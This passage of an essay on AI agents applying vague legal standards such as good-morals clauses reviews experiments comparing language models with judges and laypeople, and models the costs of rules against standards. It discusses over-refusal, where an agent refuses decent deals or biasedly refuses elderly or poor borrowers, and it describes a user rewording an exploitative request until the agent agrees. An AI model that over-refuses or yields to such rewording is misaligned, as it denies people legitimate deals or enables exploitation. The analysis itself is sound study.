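O'Keefe and colleagues treat predicting judgments as a crucial task for a law-following AI, but add that legal systems also need explanations. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that even an accurate prediction of a good judge's decision would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. This is a serious objection to an AI judge, because the person who loses deserves a decision made for reasons, but it matters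 less for an agent that only has to decide whether to send an offer.

A developer doesn't have to settle the philosophical question, because the agent can use both methods. If they disagree, that is a good sign that the agent should ask someone.

### When a vague law is cheaper

Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice between precise and vague law as a question of cost. Legislators who write a rule have to work out its content in advance, which is expensive but happens only once. Legislators who write a standard avoid that expense, but then everyone who needs advice, and every court that hears a dispute, has to work out what the standard requires in that case.

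Suppose a rule costs €1,000,000 to write and €10 each time someone uses it, while a standard costs €100,000 to write and €100 per use. The rule costs €900,000 more at the start and saves €90 per use:

900,000 ÷ 90 = 10,000 uses

The rule is cheaper than the standard only above 10,000 uses. This fits German case law fairly well. German courts have worked out numerical thresholds for consumer loans, which are very common, but not for gifts of land made from a hospital bed.

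If machines cut the cost of applying the standard to €11, the rule saves only €1 per use:

900,000 ÷ 1 = 900,000 uses

Vague law would then be the better choice in many more areas. But AI agents also increase how often a standard is applied. An agent that makes 5,000 offers a day and checks each one against the standard applies it 900,000 times in 180 days.

The result also depends heavily on how accurate the cheap answers are. Suppose the machine makes one more mistake per hundred uses than a lawyer would, and each mistake costs someone €500. That adds €5 per use, which raises the cost of the standard to €16 per use and lowers the break-even point to 150,000 uses. Costs also rise when a regulator changes its policy, as happened repeatedly with abusiveness, because people have to work out their position again.

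### Judges, students and formalists

Several experiments compare language models with human judges. In one of them, *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 US federal judges had already decided. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. Law students in the same experiment had behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried changing the model's instructions, but could not get it to behave like the judges.

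In an article that the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, Posner and Saran call human judges' apparent weakness a strength, because they can depart from a rule when it would produce a morally bad outcome. That ability is valuable, but sympathy for a defendant is a doubtful example of it, because a likeable war criminal and an unpleasant one may have the same case.

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5 on a case that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier study. After a car accident in Kansas or Nebraska, a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the claim. One forum used a rule to decide this, and the other used a more flexible standard. GPT-5 made no errors under either. The judges made some, and seemed to follow the law more often under the rule, though that difference was not statistically significant.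 Posner suggested in a lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that such consistency may also be a weakness.

A perfect score on this test is little evidence of skill in applying standards such as good morals or conscience. The test's flexible standard directs the judge to facts such as where the accident happened and where the parties live. Those facts can support different answers, but weighing them doesn't require deciding whether a driver behaved decently. There is no answer key for the anniversary fee, but the researchers could score this test by counting any departure from the outcome the law called for as an error. They acknowledged that a judge who departs from that outcome under a standard may be using discretion the standard allows.

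Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more directly relevant. It compared three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. The models were somewhat less rigid when asked to predict a judge's decision, but still far more rigid than people.

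This is awkward for general clauses, which require the reader to consider what is just in order to follow the law. An agent whose developer has told it to obey the law might treat section 138 as a matter of doubling rates and precedents, and miss an exploitative deal that fits none of them. Katz and Zamir's prediction result gives developers a modest reason to ask "what would a court decide?" as well as "is this legal?" But they used models from 2024 and 2025, and later models may balance law and justice better.

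Researchers could measure this more directly. *JusticeAxis* (2026) places a model's judgment between rigid rule application and ungrounded discretion, and scores it against three references written by lawyers. It covers only criminal cases, and a version for unconscionability would be harder to build because careful lawyers would write different references for a case like *Kobelt*.

### The same question in other words

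Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. But in *Not ready for the bench* (2025), Jonathan Choi found that models were unreliable when the wording of a contract interpretation scenario changed, in ways that differed from model to model. He extended an earlier test that had used five scenarios and 20 paraphrases of each, generating 2,000 paraphrases of each scenario instead.

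The two findings are compatible, because a model can give nearly the same answer every time it reads one version of a case and still change its answer when someone rewords the question. This is a practical weakness in a law-following AI, because its principal often writes the question. A lender who asks whether he may "exploit a confused pensioner" will get a refusal. He could then ask about "risk-based pricing for customers with limited digital engagement", and keep rewording until the agent agrees. The developer can reduce this risk by having the agent write its own description of the deal from the records before it judges.

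### Models as a survey of ordinary people

A model might be more useful as evidence of what people think than as a judge. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published experiments on laypeople, using language models in place of the human participants. He gave the models invented identities, such as a married 61-year-old homeowner with a high-school education. Each answer came from a fresh session, so earlier answers could not influence it.

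The first experiment concerned negligence. How common a precaution was affected the judgments of both people and models more than its cost did, but each factor had a larger effect on the models. On a 21-point scale, people judged the failure to take a precaution 4.98 points more harshly when 90 per cent of others took it than when 10 per cent did. For the models, the difference was 9.71 points. Whether the precaution was cheap or costly made a difference of 1.1 points for people, which was not statistically significant, and 4.41 points for the models.

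In the second experiment, a customer buys an item mainly to earn reward points and plans to give it to charity. The shop assistant lies either about what the item is or about the points. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought he had consented more fully in that case. The models reproduced this odd pattern. But when the lie was about the points, people's average rating of his consent on a seven-point scale was 4.72, while the models' average was 2.42. Anyone relying on the models would have concluded that the public sees very little consent in this case, when people were slightly inclined to see some.

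The third experiment is the most relevant to unfair terms. A company promises a customer that there are no fees, but the small print authorises $2.99 for every payment. All eight models gave the same ranking as people did: a court would probably enforce the fee, the customer had partly consented to it, and it was not very fair. But the models' fairness ratings varied widely and were lower than laypeople's, closer to those of respondents from Harvard and Yale law schools. Arbel's models were therefore a poor guide to ordinary opinion on fairness, which is the question a moral clause raises.

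Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2026), in *Majoritarian Signals*, want courts to use models as evidence when a standard depends on common practice or shared understanding, as reasonable care does. They reason that models reproduce what is frequent in their training data. In earlier work, they trained an image generator on 10,000 pictures that each showed either two or ten circles. When they asked it for 1,000 new pictures, it strongly favoured two and ten, though it drew other numbers too. They do not want courts to treat a model's output as the final answer. They argue that the weight a majority view deserves depends on why the particular standard refers to it.

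Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein's *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) opposes the wider movement to let models interpret legal texts, whose supporters think models are already "good enough" to assist judges. Grimmelmann's blog post of the same name about the article (The Laboratorium, 2025) summarises two objections, that the experimental results are brittle and arbitrary and that the usual justifications for using models don't work for judging.

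The critics have the better case on these clauses, and would even if the results were stable. A court can't use a survey or a model of what most people write to determine whose opinions the decency formula leaves out. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren themselves begin with a 2013 campaign that showed how Google's suggested searches about women reflected common prejudices. A model trained on German newspapers from 1935 would probably have supported the Hamburg court's decision. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren's proposal is more promising for narrower questions under the same clauses, such as whether customers would understand a button or what traders in a field usually do.

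### What caution costs

An agent that can't be sure whether a deal is immoral will sometimes refuse decent ones. Suppose it considers 10,000 deals, of which 2 per cent are immoral and the rest decent, and it correctly classifies 90 per cent of each kind.

Immoral deals flagged: 200 × 90 per cent = 180

Decent deals flagged: 9,800 × 10 per cent = 980

The agent flags 1,160 deals, of which 84 per cent are innocent, and misses 20 immoral ones. As with unfair contract terms, there are many false alarms because innocent deals are so much more common than immoral ones. A detector that was right 99 per cent of the time would flag 296 deals, and a third of those would still be innocent.

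Whether the agent should refuse all 1,160 deals depends on what is at stake. If each lost decent deal costs the two sides €200 together, refusing all 1,160 costs €196,000, or about €1,090 for every immoral deal prevented. That is a reasonable amount to pay to stop the dealer from buying the widow's house for €280,000 less than it is worth, but far too much to prevent an €18 overcharge. A sensible agent would therefore be quicker to refuse when the possible harm is large, even if it is just as unsure whether the deal is immoral.

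AI developers already face *over-refusal*, which makes a system less useful without making anyone safer, and under-refusal, which lets people do foreseeable harm. With moral clauses, over-refusal also falls on particular groups of people. Courts have found exploitation mostly where the victim was old, poor, ill or unable to read well, so a detector trained on their decisions may learn to flag such people. The agent would then refuse to lend to the 78-year-old with the leaking roof, even at a fair interest rate. O'Keefe and colleagues warn of a similar case, in which an AI refuses requests from men because it has learned that men commit more violent crime, and they note that this could itself break discrimination law. The agent should examine the loan's terms and how it is selling the loan before it considers who the borrower is.

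### Ways to buy predictability

Lawmakers and courts can reduce the uncertainty without giving up the clause. The German presumptions do this with numbers that an agent can check quickly, though a greedy lender can use them too.

A blacklist, such as the EU's list of unfair commercial practices, also suits software well. An agent can refuse to display a false countdown timer without any theory of fairness, and it will hardly ever refuse something decent by mistake. But new tricks still come under the general clause, and how it applies to them is as hard to predict as before.

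A *safe harbour* is the opposite of a blacklist, because it names conduct that is always allowed. For instance, a statute might provide that a loan is not unconscionable if the borrower saw three competing offers and waited a week before signing. This would reduce over-refusal more than a blacklist does, because the agent would know how to make a doubtful deal safe. The danger is that lenders will meet the conditions without protecting the borrower. In *Stubbings*, the courts could look behind the certificates of independent advice. If those certificates had been a statutory safe harbour, Stubbings might well have lost his houses. A safe harbour should therefore depend on steps that really help the weaker party, such as a week's delay, which is harder to fake than a certificate.

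The agent can also ask a human. O'Keefe and colleagues think that a law-following AI should consult lawyers in some situations, but that doing so for every legal question would make it much less useful. Even with its false alarms, the detector reduces the number of deals a lawyer must review. If a lawyer needs twenty minutes per deal and costs €120 an hour, reviewing the 1,160 flagged deals costs €46,400, far less than the €196,000 lost by refusing the wrongly flagged ones. Reviewing all 10,000 would cost €400,000.

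Human review works only if the reviewer is willing to say no, so a sales manager with a monthly target is a poor choice. Posner warns in the lecture that models produce plausible legal arguments that may not be the reasons for their decisions, so the reviewer should also see the customer's messages and not just the agent's account of them. Even then, review can't remove the uncertainty in the standard, and two lawyers might well disagree about a deal as hard to judge as Kobelt's.

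### If every agent obeyed every clause

Even an agent that never made a mistake could apply these clauses too thoroughly. O'Keefe and colleagues compare automatic compliance with perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they approve of the law, as with traffic laws. Rules that officials seldom enforce could begin to bind everywhere, although the legislature never expected such aggressive application. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that, for many laws, an AI should probably not obey perfectly.

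The worry has some force for section 138. The drafters wrote it for courts, which see a contract only if someone complains. Many people who accept a somewhat hard bargain later decide they can live with it, and an agent that refused all such bargains would take that choice away from them. But people often don't complain because they don't know their rights, as when tenants believe a void clause in their lease is binding. In those cases, an agent that follows the law strictly gives them only the protection the legislature intended.

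A further problem is that copies of a single model all misread a vague clause in the same way. Human dealers read it differently from one another, so their mistakes partly cancel out, and some of them end up in court. If the copies are all cautious, judges also won't get the cases through which they work out what a standard means. For example, if every company's agent refuses to raise the fee on the anniversary of a parent's death, no court will ever decide whether doing so is unconscionable. Regulators could fill part of this gap by ruling on proposed deals that agents submit to them, much as tax authorities in many countries do for taxpayers who ask in advance.
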